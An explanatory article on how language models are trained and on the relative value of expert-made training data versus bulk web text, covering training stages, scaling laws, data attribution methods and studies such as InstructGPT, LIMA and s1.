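# Expert-made training data and bulk web text: value, cost and how AI developers balance them

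## How a language model is trained and what data each stage uses

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters so that its output fits the data better. Developers first pre-train the model on trillions of words of bulk text, such as web pages, books and code, most of which people wrote for purposes other than training. They then post-train it on a smaller set of examples, judgments and graded problems. Some of this material is expert data, which lawyers, programmers, physicians and other specialists are paid to make for training.

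The companies behind the strongest models publish little about their data, so the best figures come from developers that release theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), the second from a group at a university in Abu Dhabi, do much the same for larger and newer models. These models all trail the leading commercial systems, and their figures are a better guide to proportions than to the amounts of data OpenAI or Anthropic uses.

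An invented legal case shows what the data look like. A builder agrees to finish a shop by 1 May, and the contract sets damages at $5,000 for each day of delay. The builder finishes 20 days late, but the owner's real loss is about $800 a day. Must the builder pay $100,000? Under general American contract law, a court enforces such a clause only if the sum was reasonable given either the loss the parties could expect when they signed or the actual loss. Otherwise the clause is a penalty, and the owner can claim only the loss it can prove.

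### Pre-training and mid-training

In pre-training, each item is a document. For the builder's case, it might be a law firm's blog post on construction contracts, with a few sentences that state the rule and many that advertise the firm. Software first cuts the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose the text so far is "a court will not enforce a clause that operates as a" and the next word is "penalty". If the model gave that word a probability of 50%, its loss on the token would be −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 90%, the loss would be about 0.11. Nobody marks which sentences matter, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all tokens, including those in the firm's telephone number.

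This average is the pre-training loss, which developers often restate as "perplexity". Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss measures how well the raw model compresses text, and that later reinforcement learning does not affect it.

Training data can run to trillions of tokens. Ettinger and colleagues started from web crawls and filtered out spam and non-English text, which left 38.7 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion. From these and other sources they assembled a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. According to *Dolma 3*, an outside summary, the mix is 76% web pages, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens, and the largest model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on 15.1 trillion.

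Mid-training keeps the same objective but gives a larger share to better or more specialised data, often in the form of questions with answers. The blog post on construction contracts might be rewritten as: "What do lawyers call a clause that fixes damages in advance? A liquidated damages clause." The Olmo developers used 100 billion tokens at this stage for their smaller model, under 2% of the number used in pre-training. The data included 101 million question-and-answer items, averaging fewer than 60 tokens each, that a model had generated from Reddit posts. The smaller model's average score in mathematics rose from 23.5 to 59.8 over this stage, but about a fifth of the tokens were synthetic mathematics, so the size of that gain is not a measure of general improvement. The model's average on multiple-choice science questions rose from 64.0 to 67.2.

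A model at this point can continue almost any text, but it may not answer a question. Given the builder's case, it may well write more exam questions, because exam questions tend to come in lists.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The usual remedy is to train on demonstrations, which are worked answers or records of actions for the model to imitate. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. For the builder's case, a lawyer would write the question and an answer. The answer would say that the clause is open to challenge because $5,000 a day is more than six times the real loss, that much depends on what the parties expected at signing, and that the owner can still recover about $16,000 if the clause is struck down. The model again learns by predicting the next token, but the training loss is normally counted only on the answer. It therefore learns the law in the demonstration, and also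 that it should respond to a question with an answer in a certain tone and at a certain length.

Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million demonstrations for their larger reasoning model. NVIDIA collected around seven million in mathematics and competitive programming alone. Other models, rather than human experts, wrote nearly all the answers in both sets. This stage can also use many tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, more than Olmo used in all of its mid-training.

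A comparison consists of a question, two answers and a judgment about which answer is better. For example, a reader marks the lawyer's careful answer as better than one that reads "Yes. The builder signed the contract and must pay". Developers commonly use these judgments in one of two ways. The first is to train a separate scoring model on many comparisons. If that model gives two answers the scores a and b, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. The second, called direct preference optimization, skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Open releases typically use between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand comparisons.

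One comparison carries much less information than a full answer, but a person can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to write either. Training on comparisons can also improve a model when imitation makes it worse. *Dolci*, an outside summary of Olmo's post-training data, describes pairs in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. Imitating the larger model's answers made Olmo worse, while training on the contrast between the two sets made it better. No person judged those pairs individually; the developers assumed that the larger model's answer would be better.

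### Graded tasks

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a problem and a way to score any attempt at it, and the model produces the attempts. The scorer, or checker, may be a program that compares the model's numerical answer with the known one or runs tests on its code, or it may be another model.

NVIDIA had its model make 16 attempts at each task. The family of methods it used weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Many versions then rescale these differences. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and training has no attempts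 to favor, so tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

No program can grade an essay on penalty clauses by matching a number. For that an expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points. One for the builder's case could look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that a court will not enforce a penalty | 2 |
| Compares $5,000 a day with both the expected and the actual loss | 3 |
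| Finds the clause doubtful on these facts without calling the result certain | 2 |
| Says that the owner can still recover its proven loss, about $16,000 | 2 |
| Notes that the law differs between states | 1 |
| Cites a case that does not exist | −5 |

A grading model checks each answer against the list. An answer that meets only the first three criteria scores 7 out of 10.

An environment puts the task in a simulated workplace or program. The model might get a folder with the contract, two years of emails and the shop's accounts, and be asked to write a memo on what the builder owes. One email from before the signing shows that the owner expected to lose $4,800 a day, because May was the shop's best month. That probably makes the clause enforceable, so the right figure becomes $100,000. The checker would combine a program that looks for the figure with a grading model that applies a rubric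 to the memo. Building this takes far more work than writing a question, because somebody has to invent the documents, hide the fact that decides the case, and make sure that no shortcut leads to a high score. NVIDIA's software tasks had such a shortcut, because the later history of the code contained the finished repair. Its engineers deleted that history and blocked the commands that could fetch it again.

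Training uses few graded tasks compared with other kinds of items. Olmo's developers trained its reasoning models on roughly 100,000 tasks, which they could use more than once. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger model on the same set for another 21 days. Its score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and from 47.6 to 68.1 on a test of following precise instructions. Its score on a measure of chat quality fell by five points.

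The stages don't always come in this order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained first on demonstrations, then on comparisons, and finally with reinforcement learning. The K2 Team instead began post-training its largest model with reinforcement learning, which it used to train five specialist models in separate fields. It then merged them and used demonstrations to improve what the merged model still did badly.

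### Who makes the expert data

The people who make training data range from casual workers to senior professionals. Crowd workers take small jobs through online marketplaces, and most of those jobs, such as judging which of two replies is more polite, require no special training. Lawyers, doctors, engineers and scientists do the work that needs their knowledge, generally as contractors and often alongside another job. A developer's own staff write the guidelines, check samples and produce some data themselves. For its chat data, NVIDIA had a model play the user and steered it with conversation strategies that people had written, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification.

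Developers often get expert-made data from specialist vendors, which recruit and screen experts, review what they write and sell the result. NVIDIA worked with vendors to get questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and it trained on office tasks from the vendor AfterQuery. In both cases, models then produced the step-by-step records of how to do the tasks. Experts also build training environments. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, combined such environments with public data to train a model that distributes work among other models, according to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026).

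### Three distinctions

Discussions of training data often treat "human", "expert" and "post-training" as names for the same thing. They answer different questions.

People wrote nearly all the bulk text that predates the spread of chatbots, but pre-training data can now also include synthetic text, which models write. In *K2-Horizon*, about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the pre-training corpus for most of its models are synthetic. A single item can also mix the two, as in many of Olmo's demonstrations, which pair a question that a person typed into a chatbot with an answer that a model wrote.

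Human-made data counts as expert or crowd work depending on the skill the task demands, whatever the kind of item. A crowd worker can compare two birthday poems well, but comparing two readings of a penalty clause takes someone who knows contract law.

The stage at which data is used does not show who made it. Most of the post-training data that NVIDIA and the Olmo developers describe is machine-made, so a developer can have an enormous post-training set while spending modestly on human work. Expert knowledge can also enter pre-training, the stage that people associate with raw web text. Some of the legal pre-training data described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* comes from a public collection of contracts in which legal experts had labelled the important clauses. NVIDIA had a model extract those clauses and turn them into questions, and where it did this badly, the engineers gave it instructions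 based on the experts' own labelling handbook. In a trial on a smaller model, this and the other legal data raised the average on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, from 64.6 to 74.7.

### What the next dollar should buy

Both pre-training and post-training seem necessary. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pre-training losses were about the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Developers have shifted computing toward post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most models got 100 times as much computing in pre-training as in post-training until about September 2024. New reasoning methods then made post-training so effective that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total computing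 than GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI did not expand post-training further partly because good post-training data takes time to design and collect.

Yet pre-training is still improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for its own models, measured on a held-out sample of the company's code. Since early 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. More text was not necessarily the cause, because larger models and better methods also lower the loss. For some versions of Olmo, the developers skipped the separate stages of demonstrations and comparisons and went straight to reinforcement learning, but they still started from a base model that had processed trillions of tokens.

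A developer already has a great deal of bulk text and some expert data, so it only has to decide what to add. With a little more money, it can license more text, hire a lawyer for another hour, or rent more computing to get more out of the data it has. Which of these improves the model most depends on what each would add to the existing data.

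## What it means for one item of data to be worth more than another

An item's marginal value is the improvement it brings when a developer adds it to the data already in use. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on a data set S, such as its score on a law exam. The marginal value of an item z is then U(S + z) − U(S), which depends on the test and on S as much as on z. A lawyer's worked answer about penalty clauses might raise the law score but not a chemistry score. It might not raise the law score either if S already contains a hundred answers like it.

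Two other quantities are often mistaken for marginal value. The average value of an item is the total gain from a body of data divided by its number of items. The value of a stage is what the model would lose if the developer skipped that stage. In an invented example, a pre-trained model scores 20 on the exam, 5,000 expert items raise this to 69, and another 5,000 raise it to 70. The stage is worth 50 points and the average item 0.005 points. But an item in the second batch added only 0.0002 points, which is the figure that matters to a developer considering a third batch.

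### Value per item, token, dollar and week

A comparison between expert data and bulk text also depends on the unit. Suppose a developer can buy either 1,000 answers written by lawyers or ten million web pages about law. Every input in this table is an assumption:

| | Lawyers' answers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Tokens | 800,000 | 10 billion |
| Cost, with computing | $150,000 | $30,000 |
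| Waiting time | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Gain on the exam | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain per item | 0.002 | 0.00000005 |
| Gain per million tokens | 2.5 | 0.00005 |
| Gain per $100,000 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Gain per week of waiting | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The lawyers' answers are worth 40,000 times as much as the web pages per item and 50,000 times as much per token, but the web pages provide more value per dollar and per week.

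The value of data is best measured per unit of whichever resource the developer is short of. Value per token matters when computing is scarce, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. It works badly for graded tasks, because the model trains on its own attempts, which can be many times longer than the task. Value per week matters before a deadline, but the ratio doesn't capture the main effect of lateness. If post-training starts in four weeks, answers that arrive in eight are worth nothing to that model. Value per item is the least informative measure, because an item can be any size. A 150,000-token treatise on contract law, which is bulk text, may well teach a model more in total than one 800-token answer, but less per token.

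These ratios also change with the amount of data bought. The developer could buy 50 million web pages for $150,000, but five times as many pages would not bring five times the gain.

### Why one more web page adds so little

For bulk text as a whole, experiments show how fast the gains shrink. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and fitted their pre-training loss with this formula, known as a scaling law:

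L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Only the third term changes with D, so differentiating it gives the fall in loss from one more token:

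−dL/dD = bB/D^(b+1)

At 15 trillion tokens, about what the largest K2-Horizon model used, B/D^b is 0.084. Multiplying by 0.28 and dividing by 15 trillion gives the reduction in loss from one more token, which is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹² for a page of 1,000 tokens. Doubling the data takes 15 billion more pages and multiplies B/D^b by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, which lowers the loss by 0.015. The next doubling takes 30 billion more pages and lowers it by 0.012.

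Because the exponent is b + 1, the marginal value of a page falls faster than the amount of data grows. The same page would have been worth 19 times as much at 1.5 trillion tokens as at 15 trillion. Between 5 billion and 15 trillion tokens, the average page lowered the loss 30 times as much as the last page did.

These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. It also implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the original team's two other methods pointed to about 20. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made matters worse. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a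 = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. At 15 trillion tokens, the three versions compare as follows:

| Constants | Gain from one more page | Gain from doubling the data | Gain from unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.013 | 0.072 |
| Refit | 0.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.007 | 0.032 |

So the refit halves the value of a page. The paper's advice to enlarge the model and its data in equal proportion has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still applies under various changes to the analysis.

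All of these figures are extrapolations, because 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest data set behind either fit. The form of the law is also uncertain. It adds separate penalties for model size and data, which implies that a page is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact, and on one collection of training runs this cut the error in predictions for larger data sets by more than half. The law also ignores differences between pages. It describes fresh text of the usual mixture and the average loss over all of it, so it gives the same value to a clear explanation of penalty clauses and to a page of telephone numbers.

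### Valuing a particular item

Items of data can lose value at different rates as a data set grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, trained simple classifiers on film reviews, images and tables, and measured what single items added to data sets of different sizes. An item's average contribution to a set of k items was close to c/k^α, with c and α specific to the item, so the ranking of two items can reverse as the set grows. If one item contributes 1/k and another 10/k^1.5, the second is worth twice as much as the first in a set of 25 and a tenth as much in a set of 10,000. Nobody has shown that the same formula holds for single items in a large language model's training data, where measuring such small effects is far harder.

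The most direct measure of an item's value is leave-one-out, which compares a model trained with the item to one trained without it. Valuing every page in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens this way would take 15 billion extra training runs. Even a single comparison is hard to interpret, because the random starting parameters and the order of the data also change the result. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the measure as an average over many runs, and notes that a stable average may take an extremely large number of them. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) could detect an effect despite the noise after enough repetitions. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of 50 items, with a small model and only 1,024 training items.

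Leave-one-out also fails when items overlap. If five pages explain penalty clauses equally well, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each page scores zero, even if removing all five would stop the model from learning the rule. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) deleted whole groups of sentences instead. Their model, trained on Wikipedia, got about 660 of 3,221 facts that the text supported right. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one half, and trained a new model. The new model got 261 of those 660 facts wrong but still got about 400 right. It also got some facts right that the first model had missed, apparently because the deletions had removed competing wrong answers, so overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. Deletions had a larger effect on grammar.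 Without sentences that showed how to use words like "anymore" after a negative, accuracy on that construction fell from 86% to 54%, close to guessing.

#### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Training on an item pushes the parameters in some direction, and if that push also lowers the loss on a test question, the item gets a positive score. The formula is

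influence = g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(item)

where each g is a gradient, the list of rates at which the loss on that text changes with each parameter. H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves, and it corrects for the fact that some parameters are easier to move than others. For a large model H is far too big to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

The method requires one pass through the data to compute the gradients, plus space to store them. Li and colleagues compressed the gradients of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters into 334 gigabytes, and could then score all the examples against 1,000 test answers in under four minutes. They did not test the method on a full pre-training corpus. In their experiment with 2,550 training runs, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was about 0.40, which may be enough to find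 promising items but not to set prices.

Repetition also makes these methods less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but under 10% when 50 documents did. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

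One problem is that the gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a model gives "penalty" a 99% probability of being the next word, a page that helped it learn to predict that word gets almost no credit. Correcting for this, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

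On real text, Sindlinger and colleagues found that 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for a fact mentioned both halves of it, while 66% mentioned just one. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) adds that influence functions do not strictly approximate leave-one-out and can miss groups of sentences that matter only together. Bulk text contains many such groups, so comparing influence scores could easily undervalue web pages relative to expert items that contain rare information.

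#### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with overlap by averaging what an item adds over every order in which the data could arrive. Suppose an invented model scores 0 with no training, 20 with pre-training alone, 0 with expert items alone and 70 with both. If pre-training comes first, it adds 20 points and the expert items add 50. If the expert items come first, they add nothing and pre-training adds 70. The Shapley values are therefore 45 for pre-training and 25 for the expert items, which sum to 70. Leaving out one stage at a time would credit pre-training with 70 points and the expert items with 50, a total of 120 for a model that scores 70.

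An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, which means about a million training runs for 20 sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead samples 64 random orders of adding the data and trains small stand-in models. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes another shortcut, which is to stop adding items once their contributions become negligible and count the rest as zero. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) also covers formulas that score items without training a model.

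In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) valued data without retraining. At each step of an ordinary training run, they estimated how much each item used in that step lowered the loss on a chosen test text, then added up the estimates. The simplest version takes hardly longer than normal training, and a version that also splits credit among near-copies takes about twice as long. In a small model trained on a well-known public collection, about 16% of the texts had negative values, and a model trained without them reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps. When the test text was mathematical, scientific papers contributed most. General web pages helped at the very start, but their value soon dropped below zero and then settled near it, so an item's value can depend on when it is used in training.

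The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit, and it can misprice a purchase. In the invented example, it gives the expert items 25 points, although a developer that has already pre-trained its model would gain 50 by adding them. Sellers can also manipulate the rule. If two sellers offer the same document, each gets half the credit, but one of them can collect two thirds by submitting it twice under different names. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) cites the broader objection that such values can be arbitrary if nobody has defined what counts as useful.

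### Exchange rates between kinds of data

Value can also be measured by how much of one kind of data it would take to replace another without changing performance. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) did this for pre-training in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained some models only on Python code, and others on English text first and then on Python. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to match a pre-trained one. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, this was about 1,000 times the Python actually used.

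When Python was scarce, the results followed the formula

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the amount of Python in characters and N the number of parameters. (For the example above, the formula gives a multiple nearer 500, so it is a rough guide.) Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only half, so the multiple falls by a factor of about 6.6. With abundant Python, pre-training even harmed the smallest models, which did worse than models trained from scratch. English text was thus worth most where Python was scarcest. Expert data is scarce in the same way, but this experiment measured only how well models predicted code, and did not involve demonstrations by experts or graded tasks.

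Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how many labelled examples a written prompt can replace. They trained a model of 355 million parameters to classify text, either by adding a generic output layer or by using a prompt that worded each problem as a passage with a blank for the model to fill in. At each level of accuracy, they counted how many fewer labelled examples the model needed with the prompt. On average, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another), about 750 on yes-or-no questions, and about 280 on a smaller inference test. On a test of word meanings it was worth about −420, meaning that it did harm.

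The prompt sometimes helped for reasons other than its meaning. When the researchers replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, the prompt kept nearly all of its value on MNLI, but on the smallest data set its value fell from 90 examples to 12.

That model is tiny by current standards and the numbers are out of date, but the method works for any two kinds of data that can bring a model to the same performance. If no amount of web text can bring a model to the level it reaches with a set of expert tasks, there is no exchange rate between the two.

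### Two deletions

A developer might train a model on 15 trillion tokens of bulk text and 100,000 graded tasks made by experts. If it deleted 10,000 of the tasks and retrained, the model would get noticeably worse at any skills that appear nowhere else in the data. Deleting 10,000 random web pages instead would raise the loss by 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ according to the published scaling law, which is too little for any test to detect.

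This suggests that an expert-made task is probably worth more than a web page. But 10,000 items are a tenth of the tasks and less than 0.0001% of the pages. Deleting a tenth of the pages, about 1.5 billion, would raise the loss by about 0.0025. The effect also depends on which items are deleted. If the 10,000 pages were the only ones on some rare disease, the model might no longer be able to answer questions about it, whereas deleting 10,000 tasks that closely resemble the other 90,000 might make little difference.

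Now suppose the developer deletes all of its pre-training data and keeps every expert item, with 100,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. At that size the third term of the scaling law is 2.36 instead of 0.084, so the model would typically give the correct next token about a tenth of the probability it gave before. The law is only a rough guide so far below the range of the experiments, but Hernandez and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Their models trained from scratch on a small amount of Python soon stopped improving as parameters were added, while the pre-trained models kept getting better.

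The graded tasks would be even less useful. A model without pre-training produces random tokens, so every attempt at a legal memo fails and training has nothing to reinforce. The expert's rubric would have zero marginal value, even though its quality hasn't changed.

Pre-training as a whole therefore accounts for nearly everything the model can do, although one more page adds almost no value. Water and diamonds are the textbook example of this pattern, since people cannot live without water but pay far more for a diamond than for another glass of water. In image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that later performance depended most on the amount of pre-training data and only modestly on the amount of fine-tuning data.

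It does not follow that more bulk text always makes expert items more valuable. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted the loss of a fine-tuned model with

L = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E

where p is the amount of pre-training data, f the amount of fine-tuning data, and G a gap between the two kinds of text that no amount of pre-training closes. More pre-training shrinks the bracket, so each further fine-tuning item lowers the loss by less. Here bulk text partly replaces the item. With graded tasks, the effect can go either way, because a model learns only from tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Better pre-training can bring the memo on the builder's contract within a model's reach, and still better pre-training can make it too easy to teach anything, though the lawyer's fee stays the same.

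## Why a few thousand expert examples can change a model so much

According to the scaling law, another thousand web pages would lower a large model's pre-training loss by about a billionth. A thousand worked answers can turn the same model from one that adds more exam questions to a list into one that answers them. Researchers usually explain this by elicitation, which means bringing out abilities that the model already has. The argument runs as follows:

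1. Pre-training gives a model abilities that it does not show reliably.
2. Bulk text seldom records the behaviour that developers want, such as the steps of professional work.
3. A few demonstrations can select that behaviour and strengthen it.
4. So one more demonstration changes the model more than one more web page does.

Early models had many such hidden abilities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a pre-trained OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, replied with three more requests for stories. A fine-tuned version wrote the story. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 explained it only about half the time. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the point, but the fine-tuning data contained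 very little French or code, so the model must have learned both in pre-training.

A rough model makes the idea more exact. Suppose a pre-trained model first settles on a kind of document and then writes it. For the builder's case,

P(good answer) = P(it writes an answer) × P(the answer is good, if it writes one)

If the first factor were 2% and the second 60% (both figures are invented), the model would give a good answer 1.2% of the time. If demonstrations then raised the first factor to 95%, it would give a good answer 57% of the time, nearly fifty times as often, without having learned any more law. To get beyond 60%, training has to raise the second factor. Most of the disagreement about elicitation is about how much a few examples can raise it.

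Bulk web text shows how experts work in some fields more than in others. Courts publish opinions on penalty clauses, but hardly anyone publishes a record of a lawyer reading two years of emails, doubting a figure, checking it against the accounts and rewriting the memo. In mathematics and programming, the web is full of worked solutions, but even these often leave out part of the process. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the answers people write for training often omit the reflection and checking that went into them. Paying an expert for a polished answer therefore doesn't necessarily provide the missing steps.

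### InstructGPT and LIMA

The French frog example comes from the project that produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, trained a scoring model on the rankings, and used the scoring model for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour.

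Training the largest model on demonstrations took only 0.13% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3, and the version with reinforcement learning took 1.6%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for what their customers wanted, post-training was a better investment than a larger model.

The demonstrations account for only part of the improvement. Models that OpenAI trained on demonstrations alone beat a well-prompted GPT-3 but lost to those that also learned from the rankings. The contractors weren't specialists like the lawyer in the builder's case. OpenAI chose them for their handling of sensitive prompts and their agreement with its researchers, and generally told them to skip judgments that required expertise they lacked. They mainly rated whether the model did what the user asked. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and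 mixing pre-training text back in only partly reversed the drop. InstructGPT is good evidence that a small data set can select a behaviour, but it is only weak evidence about professional knowledge.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, and in 65% against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 examples that another group had generated automatically.

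Two smaller experiments in the paper suggest what makes an example valuable. The first used a 7-billion-parameter model and examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Using sixteen times as many examples brought no improvement, while filtering them for quality and style raised the average grade, assigned by ChatGPT, by half a point on a six-point scale. The second added 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples, which had contained none. In ten test conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. The 30 conversations helped so much because the data had nothing like them, whereas the extra Stack Exchange answers resembled thousands of others.

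Zhou and colleagues designed LIMA to test their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. They took the results as strong support for the hypothesis.

Most of LIMA's 1,000 examples were web pages, though it is often taken as proof of the value of human-written demonstrations. The researchers used automatic filters and manual selection to choose 750 pages from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and Reddit. They took another 50 examples from a public collection of language tasks and wrote only 200 themselves. So the web already contained the wanted behaviour, scattered among much other text. A Stack Exchange answer is one of billions of documents in pre-training, but in LIMA it was one of 1,000, and the model went through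 it at least five times at the very end of training. Some of a demonstration's large effect comes from this concentrated use. An expert's answer should therefore be compared with a carefully chosen web page used in the same way, which is a harder test than comparing it with the average page.

### When a model writes the answers

Later work used answers written by a model instead of by people. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and questions that either of two existing models could already solve. From the rest they drew questions across 50 fields, favouring those with long reasoning, and combined them with 384 questions from sources they already trusted to make 1,000 examples. Training a 32-billion-parameter model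 on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

They also trained the model on other selections from the same pool and tested each version on the 2024 AIME:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7 |
| 1,000, chosen only for variety of field | 26.7 |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 36.7 |
| 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 |

The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and training on the full set beat training on the best 1,000 examples by one problem. Taken at face value, the selected examples added 0.023 points each, and the remaining 58,000 added 0.00006 points each. Changing which 1,000 examples were used made a difference of up to seven problems.

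A grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers in the selected set to be correct, so the examples can't have worked mainly by supplying right answers. Muennighoff and colleagues think pre-training had already exposed their model to a lot of reasoning, which their examples then "activated".

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that the ability to reason is latent in the pre-trained parameters. But s1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of Alibaba's post-training.

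Other developers also got better results with more examples. Two models of the same size, each trained on 17,000 model-written examples, scored 43.3 and 63.3, and one that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 scored 72.6. Different models wrote these sets, so the number of examples may explain only part of the gap. But the higher scores at least show that s1 had not reached the limit of what demonstrations could add.

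*LIMO* (2025) reports that, after training on 817 examples, a model scored 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, and did better than models trained on 100 times as many. According to the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025), the selection favoured hard, varied questions and well-organised, carefully verified solutions. LIMO's developers say such a result requires pre-training that covered the field well enough and examples that show the model how to use what it knows. Because of the first requirement, 817 examples are unlikely to do the same for a branch of law that the bulk text barely covers.

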